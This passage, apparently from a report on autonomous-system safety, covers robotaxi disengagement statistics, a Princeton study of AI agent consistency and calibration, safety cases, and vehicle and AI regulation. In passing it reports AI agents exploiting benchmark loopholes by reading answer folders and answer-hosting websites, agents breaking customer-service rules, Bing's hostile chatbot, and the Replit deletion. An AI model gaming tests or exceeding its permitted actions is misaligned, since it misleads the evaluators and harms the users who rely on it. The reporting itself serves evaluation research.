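The simplest version of this model treats disengagements as independent, but they may come in clusters. For example, roadworks on a regular route could cause ten in one week. Changes in routes or in the fleet can also make some months much worse than others. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what it would be for independent events, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error for Waymo by the square root of 2.03. The table converts their corrected results into percentages.

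| Company | Disengagements | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's slight improvement is indistinguishable from no change, while the improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain. A fall of 7 per cent a month would cut a rate by about 82 per cent in two years. But Waymo had the lowest rate per mile of the four, so its flat trend did not mean it was behind.

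The disengagement rate can fall without better software, for example if a company chooses easier streets or tells its test drivers to intervene less readily. The count misses dangers that the test driver didn't notice, and it includes cases in which a cautious driver took over although the car would have coped. The records don't show how severe a crash would have been, and Pan and colleagues warn against adding crashes and disengagements together. A count of takeovers also couldn't show what Cruise's car would do after hitting someone when it had no driver on board, which became the crucial question four years later.

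### What an update does to the evidence

Waymo's cars drove their 271.3 million miles on many versions of its software. If an update changes how the car responds to cyclists, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about cyclists, though they may still be good evidence about the brakes. Counting all the miles assumes that the new version is at least as safe as the old ones. An analyst can avoid that assumption by counting only the miles since the update, but this discards most of the data.

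If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives a major update every six weeks, each version covers 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, the rule of three could show only that the version's fatality rate was below 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the US average that Kalra and Paddock used. Each version would be replaced before there was enough data on deaths to show that it was safe. Injury crashes are frequent enough to allow a comparison within the six weeks. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, 24 million miles would produce about 90 of them, so a version that had only 16 would clearly have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers.

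Waymo mostly pools data from different versions of its software, because splitting the data into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and says it evaluates each new release separately before use. The pooled record is good evidence that Waymo's development process has produced safe software so far, but weaker evidence that the newest version is safe.

Reliability-growth models offer a compromise between pooling everything and starting again. They treat each update as a repair and estimate how the failure rate changes as repairs accumulate. In a common version, the expected number of failures after t miles is

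N(t) = a × t^b

where a sets the scale and b the trend. If b is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if b is less than 1, it is falling. Suppose a fleet has 100 failures in its first million miles and 200 by the end of its fourth, which makes b equal to 0.5. Its average over the four million miles is 50 failures per million. The current rate is b × N(t)/t, or 25 per million, and that is the better guide to the next trip.

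Different curves can fit the same failure history but give different forecasts. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier study of the California records that compared four curves and found reliability growth at some companies. They also recommend comparing failures before and after each change. This needs a lot of data, because even a drop from 30 failures in 10 million miles to 18 in the next 10 million could be due to chance.

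Predicting from a smooth curve also depends on the next update resembling the previous ones. An update can introduce a new fault, as Knight Capital's did, and a fleet's average failure rate can keep falling while one defect remains, such as the problem with closed lanes that led to recalls at Waymo. Butler and Finelli had a more basic reason to doubt that growth models could support billion-hour claims. The models are fitted to past failures, so they have the least data when the failure in question has never occurred.

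## How consistent are AI agents from one attempt to the next?

An AI agent can fail a task it completed an hour earlier, even if nobody has updated it since. A success rate alone does not show this inconsistency, because it combines tasks the agent always fails with tasks it fails only sometimes.

### Two agents that succeed nine times in ten

Suppose two agents handle refund requests for an airline, and both succeed 90 per cent of the time. The requests come in ten equally common kinds. The erratic agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every request. The steady agent always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, refunds for group bookings. If the airline sends group bookings to its staff, the steady agent will make no mistakes. The airline cannot prevent the erratic agent's mistakes this way, because they could occur on any request.

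One measure that separates the two agents is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. Over eight attempts, the erratic agent's pass^k is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, and the steady agent's is 90 per cent. Another measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. By this measure the erratic agent does better, at almost exactly 100 per cent, while the steady one stays at 90. Pass@k may matter more to a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works, but it is less useful to an airline whose customers each get one attempt.

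Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic agent scores 0.64 and the steady one 1. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate beside it.

Testers have to estimate an agent's chance of succeeding at each task from a few attempts, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent's success on every task were a coin toss, its true consistency score would be 0, but its average score in a test with five attempts per task would be 0.2, because a few tosses often land mostly the same way by chance.

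### Why identical requests produce different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for each candidate. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable candidate, so the same request should always produce the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

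One reason is that computers using floating-point arithmetic keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Running a model takes an enormous number of additions, which the chip divides among many small processors, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run.

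Other customers' requests can also affect the order of the sums, because servers process requests in batches and the size of a batch can change how the software splits up the sums. An agent may therefore get slightly different numbers at a busy time than at a quiet one. These differences change the agent's choice of word only when two candidates for the next word are almost tied. But one different word early in a task can send the agent to a different web page, which may change everything it does afterwards.

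Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, to remove deliberate randomness. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had no such setting, so they ran on their makers' defaults. The test environment could also vary, because some tasks used live web pages and others involved a simulated customer whose wording could change. A real user would also experience this variation, but it makes it hard to tell what caused any one difference between attempts.

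### The Princeton study

The Princeton University study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It uses two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, calculation or reading files, and people typically answer more than 90 per cent of them correctly. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds in a simulated database. It succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

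The researchers ran each task five times, then tried five rewordings of it. They also made tools fail at random and changed the format of data, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity. They grouped the results into four dimensions.

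| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, steps and costs repeat | Average of the scores for outcomes, steps and resources |
| Robustness | Success after rewording, format changes and tool faults | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1, averaged over the three changes |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
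| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

In the predictability formula, c is the agent's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90 per cent confident loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The score for steps compares the kinds of action the agent takes and their order. The score for resources falls as cost, time and the number of actions become more variable. If each typically varied by half its average, the score would be e^(−0.5), or 0.61.

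Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. If an agent behaved well on 99 per cent of tasks and did catastrophic harm on the rest, its score would barely drop. They want users to set a separate, hard limit against any decline in safety.

The separate safety score partly shares this weakness. It gives minor violations a weight of 0.25 and the most serious a weight of 1, so an agent with one disastrous violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with four minor ones. An airline would need to look at the violations themselves to tell the two agents apart.

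### Small gains in reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of development greatly improved accuracy but improved reliability only slightly. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 models' average accuracy on the two benchmarks ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, while their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87.

The table lists τ-bench scores for seven of the models, in order of release. They come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, its matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku, and its *Provider* page for Google.

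| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Share of accuracy kept after rewording | Tasks without a violation | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.76 | 100% | 36% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 71.8% | 0.66 | 79% | 88% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 59.0% | 0.73 | 83% | 86% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.79 | 87% | 95% | 0.81 |
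| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 82.1% | 0.79 | 84% | 94% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.83 | 100% | 94% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.8% | 0.86 | 92% | 97% | 0.86 |

An agent can fail most of its tasks and still score fairly high on overall reliability, shown in the last column. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.70, although it completed only a fifth of the tasks and broke a rule in nearly two-thirds of them. It was consistent largely because it kept failing at the same tasks, and rewording could not reduce its accuracy much because its accuracy was already so low.

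The size of the gains in reliability depends partly on the model. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy on GAIA rose from 46.7 to 79.2 per cent and overall reliability from 0.74 to 0.84. The share of failed attempts fell by 61 per cent and the gap to perfect reliability by 38 per cent, so reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, but the gain was not negligible.

GPT-5.5 did worse on GAIA, with an outcome consistency of 0.60, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. This means two attempts at the same question had different outcomes at least a quarter of the time. Princeton reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

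The τ-bench scores are detailed enough to work out how many tasks had mixed results. They fit three attempts per task rather than the five the paper describes. For example, GPT-5.5's 79.5 per cent matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, but no whole number of successes in 130. If there were three attempts, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks, a pass^3 of about 70 per cent, and had mixed results on another 5, which brings its pass@3 to about 90 per cent. Of its 16 failures, between 7 and 10 were on tasks it also completed at least once.

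By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on 6 tasks. The two models' outcome consistency therefore differs by one task, which is far too little to show that either is more consistent.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and were sometimes less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between attempts. Agents also tended to repeat the same kinds of action in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Their use of computing time varied too, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to budget.

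### Rewording and broken tools

The rewordings imitated the way people type, with abbreviations, missing capitals and small mistakes. They hurt some models much more than others. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69 per cent of its normal accuracy, while Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues think rewording does more damage on GAIA because its tasks are more open. A slight misreading there can lead the agent to start with the wrong web search, but it may not matter on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions make sense.

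GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, with instructions to preserve every detail. The paper describes no checks beyond removing stray formatting and very short versions. If some rewordings omitted details, the agents would look more sensitive to wording than they are.

Most agents handled tool faults well, with little or no loss of accuracy. The researchers injected a fault into 20 per cent of calls to tools, usually a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests. But the published code shows that the test software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of recovery. The share of calls that ended in a lasting fault was therefore

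0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2 per cent. In a task with 20 calls, the agent would have had a 35 per cent chance of meeting at least one lasting fault. Without the automatic retries, the chance would have been 99 per cent. The result is good evidence that an agent can cope with brief faults when its software retries failed calls, but weak evidence about a long outage. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that their format changes cover only some of the disruption that agents meet in use.

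### Confidence and broken rules

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination, which helps users choose which answers to check, improved less steadily. On GAIA, the calibration score rose from 0.63 in Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 in Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the discrimination score fell from 0.77 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. On τ-bench, however, discrimination rose from 0.57 in GPT-5.2 to 0.72 in GPT-5.5.

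Newer models also broke fewer rules, though most of the improvement is over much older models. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.2 in about 5 per cent, a difference of one attempt out of 78. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and serious violations were rare. GPT-4o judged whether rules were broken, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation because its judgements can be unreliable.

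### Mistakes in the tests

The study used two benchmarks, which cover only a small part of what agents do. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, and another scaffold might have produced different results. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the results do not cover later models. Using a temperature of zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the higher temperature that some need for their best accuracy.

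The researchers found more basic problems in GAIA. Agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and file names revealed which benchmark they were taking. In many cases, agents went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The Princeton team closed these loopholes for the final version of the study and fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

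Errors in τ-bench made most agents look less well calibrated than they were, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The errors also made some agents look less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's outcome consistency was 0.48 on the original 50 tasks and 0.66 on the 26 verified ones. Its calibration score rose from 0.56 to 0.77.

The formula for outcome consistency was also wrong at first. It gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded twice. Four readers of an early version pointed out the mistake, and the researchers replaced the formula with (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on the task. The corrections make the final results more trustworthy, but also show how much a reliability score can depend on the test.

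Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have exposed, before release, the weaknesses behind several real failures, including the Replit deletion. Their claim is plausible for the missing safeguards, but the right test is easier to choose once an accident has happened.

### Would a more capable model solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency still needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. At the same accuracy, one model may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which lets engineers find and fix the problems, while another fails on different tasks each time. They accept that a perfect model might not need the separate measurement, since a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it reports complete confidence. But they expect researchers to keep making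 harder benchmarks as models improve.

Accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. If an agent's success rate is a, its outcome consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at 60 per cent accuracy, 0.36 at 80 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. Part of any rise in consistency therefore follows mathematically from better accuracy.

Even so, 99 per cent may not be enough for an agent that works unsupervised. An agent handling 10,000 requests a day would fail on about 100 of them, and the airline would still need to know whether those failures were predictable. If every request carried the same 1 per cent risk of failure, the agent would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same request (pass^k with k = 8).

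Consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks for party ideas does not want the same list every time, and an agent that tries different approaches may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest that users leave out or reweight measures that do not suit their purpose.

### Longer tasks and conversations

AI agents usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. Using a set of mostly software tasks, it estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In December 2025 it estimated this length at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. For an 80 per cent success rate, the estimate was only 27 minutes.

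METR has since revised its tasks and estimates, and newer models can complete longer tasks, but the gap shows how much the 50 per cent figure would mislead someone who needs dependable work. Extending the same curve to 99 per cent success gives a task length of about seven seconds, which is too far beyond the measurements to take literally but does show how slowly the success rate rises as tasks get shorter. The figures also do not distinguish erratic agents from consistent ones, since a model with an 80 per cent success rate may always fail the same fifth of the tasks.

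The length of a task matters partly because a small risk of failure at each step adds up. An agent that checks its work may catch some of its mistakes. But an agent that saves a wrong fact in its notes may make more mistakes, because it will rely on that fact again.

Long conversations can cause similar trouble. In 2023, Microsoft released a preview of its Bing chatbot, which invented facts and sometimes became hostile or declared affection for users during long exchanges. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. Rabanser and colleagues interpret this as a tacit admission that the chatbot became less reliable as a conversation went on. Their own tests stopped each task after five minutes on τ-bench and ten on GAIA, so they provide no evidence about sessions that last for hours, which the researchers list as a subject for future research.

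### Agents that fail together

Having three agents attempt a task and accepting the majority answer can correct erratic failures but not consistent ones. If each agent is right 90 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. Three copies of the erratic agent would achieve this, but three copies of the steady agent would still be right only 90 per cent of the time, because all three would fail on group bookings.

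Real agents are probably in between. Suppose each of three agents fails on 10 per cent of tasks, and all three fail together on half of those. If their other failures are independent, the majority is wrong on about 5.8 per cent of tasks, which is better than one agent but about twice the 2.8 per cent expected under full independence. GPT-5.5 appears to have made three attempts at each τ-bench task, and a majority succeeded on either 19 or 21 of the 26 tasks (73 or 81 per cent). Its single-attempt accuracy was 79.5 per cent, so voting would hardly have improved it and might have lowered it.

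Voting also requires answers that software can compare before anyone acts on them. For example, three agents can each propose a refund for the same purchase, but the system must issue no more than one.

Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. These results suggest that copies of one model gain less from voting than they would if they failed independently. Agents built on different models may also share weaknesses, so Rabanser and colleagues want researchers to measure how varied a group of agents is instead of counting its members.

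Passing work along a chain of agents creates another risk, because one agent's invented fact can become the next agent's starting point. Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, which found that when no agent in a chain gets new information from outside, an ideal single decision-maker with the same information can do at least as well. The chain becomes less reliable when handovers distort that information. An agent that checks a refund should therefore look up the booking itself, because the first agent's summary may already contain the mistake.

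## What must be shown before an AI system is put into use?

Test results alone do not show that a system is fit for use. Somebody has to connect them to a claim about what the system will do, and somebody else has to accept that claim. Engineers usually connect the two in a safety case, which is a written argument backed by evidence. Some laws now require a safety case, while others require audited processes, a passed test or compliance with a numerical threshold.

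### A safety case for one claim

A full safety case for a robotaxi contains many claims. One might concern the danger that Cruise's car exposed in San Francisco: "After the car touches anything, it will not move while a person is under or against it." A hypothetical case for that claim could have three steps.

| Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects every contact with a person | It detected all 600 staged impacts with adult and child dummies | The dummies affect the sensors as people would |
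| Any contact locks the wheels, whatever the software thinks it hit | The lock held in 5,000 simulations in which engineers gave the software a wrong position for the object | No other program can release the lock |
| Only a remote assistant can release the lock, after looking at images from under and around the car | Assistants kept the car still in all 200 trials with a dummy underneath | On the road, the lenses are as clean and the assistants as unhurried as in the trials |

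The case also assumes that staying put is safe, which would be false on a railway crossing. The company should list in advance the events that would void the claim:

- a real contact that the car failed to detect
- any movement with a person underneath
- a change to the sensors, the cameras or the locking software
- a move to a city with snow, which could cover the cameras

The trials do not yet support the claim that the car "will not" drive off with somebody underneath. By the rule of three, a car that detected all 600 test impacts could still miss up to 0.5 per cent of contacts, and assistants who made 200 good decisions without an error could still get up to 1.5 per cent wrong. If both rates were that high, the car would drive off in about 1 in 50 cases where somebody was underneath. The company has to run more trials or replace "will not" with a weaker claim.

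Cruise's design lacked the second step, because the car's response depended on its software's estimate of the person's position. A reviewer who saw that dependence written down would have had good reason to ask what the car would do if the estimate was wrong.

### Grading a hazard

Companies cannot give every hazard this much attention. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, engineers grade each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (probably fatal). Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and goes up to E4. Controllability measures how easily the driver or other people could prevent the harm, from C0 (easily) to C3 (with difficulty or not at all).

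The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the same level as the standard's table: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management. Higher levels require stricter design, review and testing.

Suppose a steering fault pulls a car gently sideways at motorway speed. A crash could kill (S3) and the car is often on motorways (E4), but nearly every driver could correct the steering (C1), so the total is 8 and the grade is B. In a driverless car, nobody can correct the same fault, so the controllability rating becomes C3 and the grade becomes D. Koopman and Widen call the controllability rating potentially problematic for such vehicles.

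They also point out that manufacturers usually treat a car as safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks. A thousand hazards that each kill somebody once in 10 billion hours will together kill somebody once in 10 million hours.

### Standards for learned systems

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, makes the safety case its central requirement. It highly recommends summing the risks of the whole vehicle, and gives long lists of things that the case's writers must consider. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the case still holds once the vehicles are in use. For the robotaxi above, one indicator could be the number of dents that depot staff find with no matching contact in the car's records.

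These indicators matter because no amount of testing will reveal every hazard of a public road. Suppose there are 100,000 rare hazards, and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles on average. A fleet would meet one of them about every 1,000 miles, yet 10 million miles of testing would reveal fewer than a tenth of them. According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 21448, the standard for performance limitations, presumes that a developer can reduce risk to a reasonable level before release. UL 4600 allows for substantial uncertainty about whether the developer has done so.

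ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two ISO standards to AI components in road vehicles. Developers have to set requirements for the training data and keep checking the data against them as it changes. For pedestrian detection, that could mean stating how many images must show people lying on the ground, and in what light. Developers then have to argue that the remaining errors are tolerable in the vehicle.

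NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) classifies UL 4600 as a process measure rather than an engineering measure of what the vehicle can do. A company can follow such a standard carefully and still build a car that drives badly.

### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval, which a vehicle design needs before a manufacturer can sell it across the EU. It combines requirements for a process, tested behaviour and a measured result.

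The process is a safety management system, meaning the roles, procedures and records a manufacturer uses to find and reduce risks. The approval authority audits this system and makes spot checks to see whether the manufacturer does what its documents describe.

The behaviour requirements are much more specific. At speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 kilometres per hour, or a cyclist at up to 15. If something hides them, it must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 kilometres per hour. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is more than

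v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β the braking rate, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most vehicles the regulation sets these at 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. With a difference of 60 kilometres per hour, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. It applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, but regardless of the weather. Few cars could brake at 6 m/s² on snow, so a manufacturer that wanted to operate there would presumably have to use the regulation's provision for justifying different figures.

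The EU's regulation on driverless cars suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may propose another measure. A manufacturer cannot confirm before release that its car meets this limit, because that would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. Even 1,500 cars, the most of one driverless type that a manufacturer may register in a year under the EU's small-series scheme, would have to drive day and night for 2.3 years. The manufacturer therefore has to argue from simulations, trials and less serious incidents that its car will meet the limit.

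Rules of behaviour also have gaps, because they cover only what their drafters foresaw. After a crash, a self-driving car must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, and it may resume normal operation only after its self-checks or a person have confirmed that it is in a safe state. This rule might not have kept Cruise's car from pulling over, because the car had no hardware failure for a self-check to find.

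A test can also depend on a choice that the manufacturer makes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards allowing unlimited sales of cars that park themselves, at up to 30 kilometres per hour. Such a car must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in its path. Testers put the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, in up to eight places, including behind a bend on a ramp. The approval authority decides what counts as a pass, but the manufacturer specifies the object. A car that avoids a metre-tall dummy in every test may still hit a crawling toddler, so the authority needs to assess the choice of dummy as well as the result.

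### The UN regulation on automated driving

*UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international framework for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The framework has two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The UN Regulation is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and the Global Technical Regulation is for members of a treaty that includes the United States.

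Japan's representative told the forum that both versions rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must also show that their simulators are credible and that the car drives at least as well as a competent human.

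Manufacturers can largely choose how to show that a car meets the standard of a "competent and careful human driver". Guidance proposed for the regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats this driver as a general concept. A manufacturer may compare its car with crash data for a group of drivers, with a model of how a good driver behaves, or with both, and must explain its choice. This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but it means that two cars could meet the same standard by being compared with quite different drivers.

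The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. It becomes binding after six months, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. UN News had expected this to take about a month. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries under the other treaty must start their own process for adopting all or part of the rules. They may decide against adoption if they give notice and a reason, so the United States could vote for the rules and never apply them.

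### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main safety duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. They do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval laws. An agent that handles refunds or deletes a shop's customer accounts is generally not on the high-risk list, even if it could do serious damage.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against their own tendency to trust it too much, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state", which rules out simply cutting the power to a standing humanoid robot.

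The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy and robustness, requires providers to declare in the system's instructions how accurate it is and which metrics they used. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the provider may use redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, to achieve this. If the system continues to learn after release, the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires the provider to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

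The article requires a measured result but sets no minimum beyond an "appropriate" level. A system may also be less accurate in the buyer's setting than declared, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis model.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The amendment took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

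### Factory robots and medical software

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to apply from January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess any machine that relies for safety on a machine-learning component with "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer must also make it possible to record the safety decisions of such software and keep the records for a year. The supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must be able to stop it remotely or send it to a safe position.

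A camera system that keeps learning to recognise people needs the outside assessment if it decides when a warehouse robot stops. It probably does not need it if a conventional laser scanner stops the robot and the learned software only picks the route. The rule gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning systems out of the safety function, which is also the idea behind the Simplex architecture.

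An update to medical software can invalidate the evidence on which a regulator approved the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application for a significant change. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the product. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their risks. The company may then release any update that follows the plan without a new application.

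For a hospital alert, a plan might allow retraining every three months on data from recent patients. The company could release the new version only if that version found at least 80 per cent of cases in a fixed set of test records and did no worse than the old version in any age group. The company would need to submit a new application to use the alert for another disease.

This requires a measured result, and the requirement is agreed before anyone knows that result. It is only as good as the measure it uses. The sepsis model that Kamran and colleagues tested scored much better when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Under a plan that used that measure, update after update could pass without making the warnings more useful.

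### Is a better average enough?

These rules reflect a disagreement about what a manufacturer should have to prove. One view is that a driverless car is safe enough if it injures fewer people than human drivers would in the same places. Its supporters argue that the victims of delay are as real as the victims of a bad design, even though nobody can identify them. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND found that, in most of the scenarios they modelled, releasing cars that were 10 per cent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. The result depends on how quickly the cars spread and improve.

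EU law judges self-driving cars partly by comparison with human driving. The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. It also requires the car to obey traffic law and forbids a design that protects people inside the car at the expense of those outside.

Koopman and Widen think that an average safety record, however good, is not enough. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. A city that had 100 deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, would then have 50, 40 of them pedestrians. All of the benefit would go to passengers, while pedestrians would be in more danger than before. Robotaxis that were exactly as safe as human drivers could also increase total deaths by drawing passengers away from buses and trains, which are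 much safer than cars.

Koopman and Widen's other objection is that a good overall safety record does not excuse particular acts. Even if rolling through stop signs reduced rear-end collisions, a company that programmed its cars to do so would be automating a breach of the law. If one of those cars hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, the company could be liable for negligence. Similarly, a human driver who runs somebody over at a red light cannot use thirty years of careful driving as a defence. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, also looks for a specific defect or a pattern of harm, and has not historically weighed it against the vehicle's overall record.

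Some of their evidence is weaker than their argument. Of 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. It is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency crews, so the count does not show that the cars behaved worse there. The pedestrian example also does not describe Waymo's record so far, in which injuries to pedestrians and cyclists have fallen along with other injuries.

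People who defend judging safety by the average can reply that constraints also lead to deaths, and Koopman and Widen accept that some might reduce net safety. Suppose a fleet would prevent ten deaths a year and cause one through a known defect. If a regulator keeps it off the road for two years while engineers fix the defect, 18 more people die than if it had been allowed to operate. Pedestrians already bear much of the risk from today's traffic, and human drivers don't have to justify that before they get a licence.

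That reply is strong when the only options are releasing the fleet and banning it, but there are usually others. The company can keep the service running but close one street to its cars, lower their speed or keep them still after a collision. When such options exist, a good average does not justify leaving the defect alone. Koopman and Widen would make acceptable overall risk one of several constraints that a system must meet, alongside limits on particular behaviour and on patterns of harm.

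Before release, an AI system has no average safety record from actual use, so the case for releasing it must rest on tests, simulations and argument. Even Cruise's cars, which were already in service, had driven too few miles before the San Francisco crash to establish a rate for serious injuries. The average carries more weight later, when it can be a reason not to withdraw an entire fleet with a long record because of one defect.

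### When a safety case persuades only its authors

Safety cases have failed badly before. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case that should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified".

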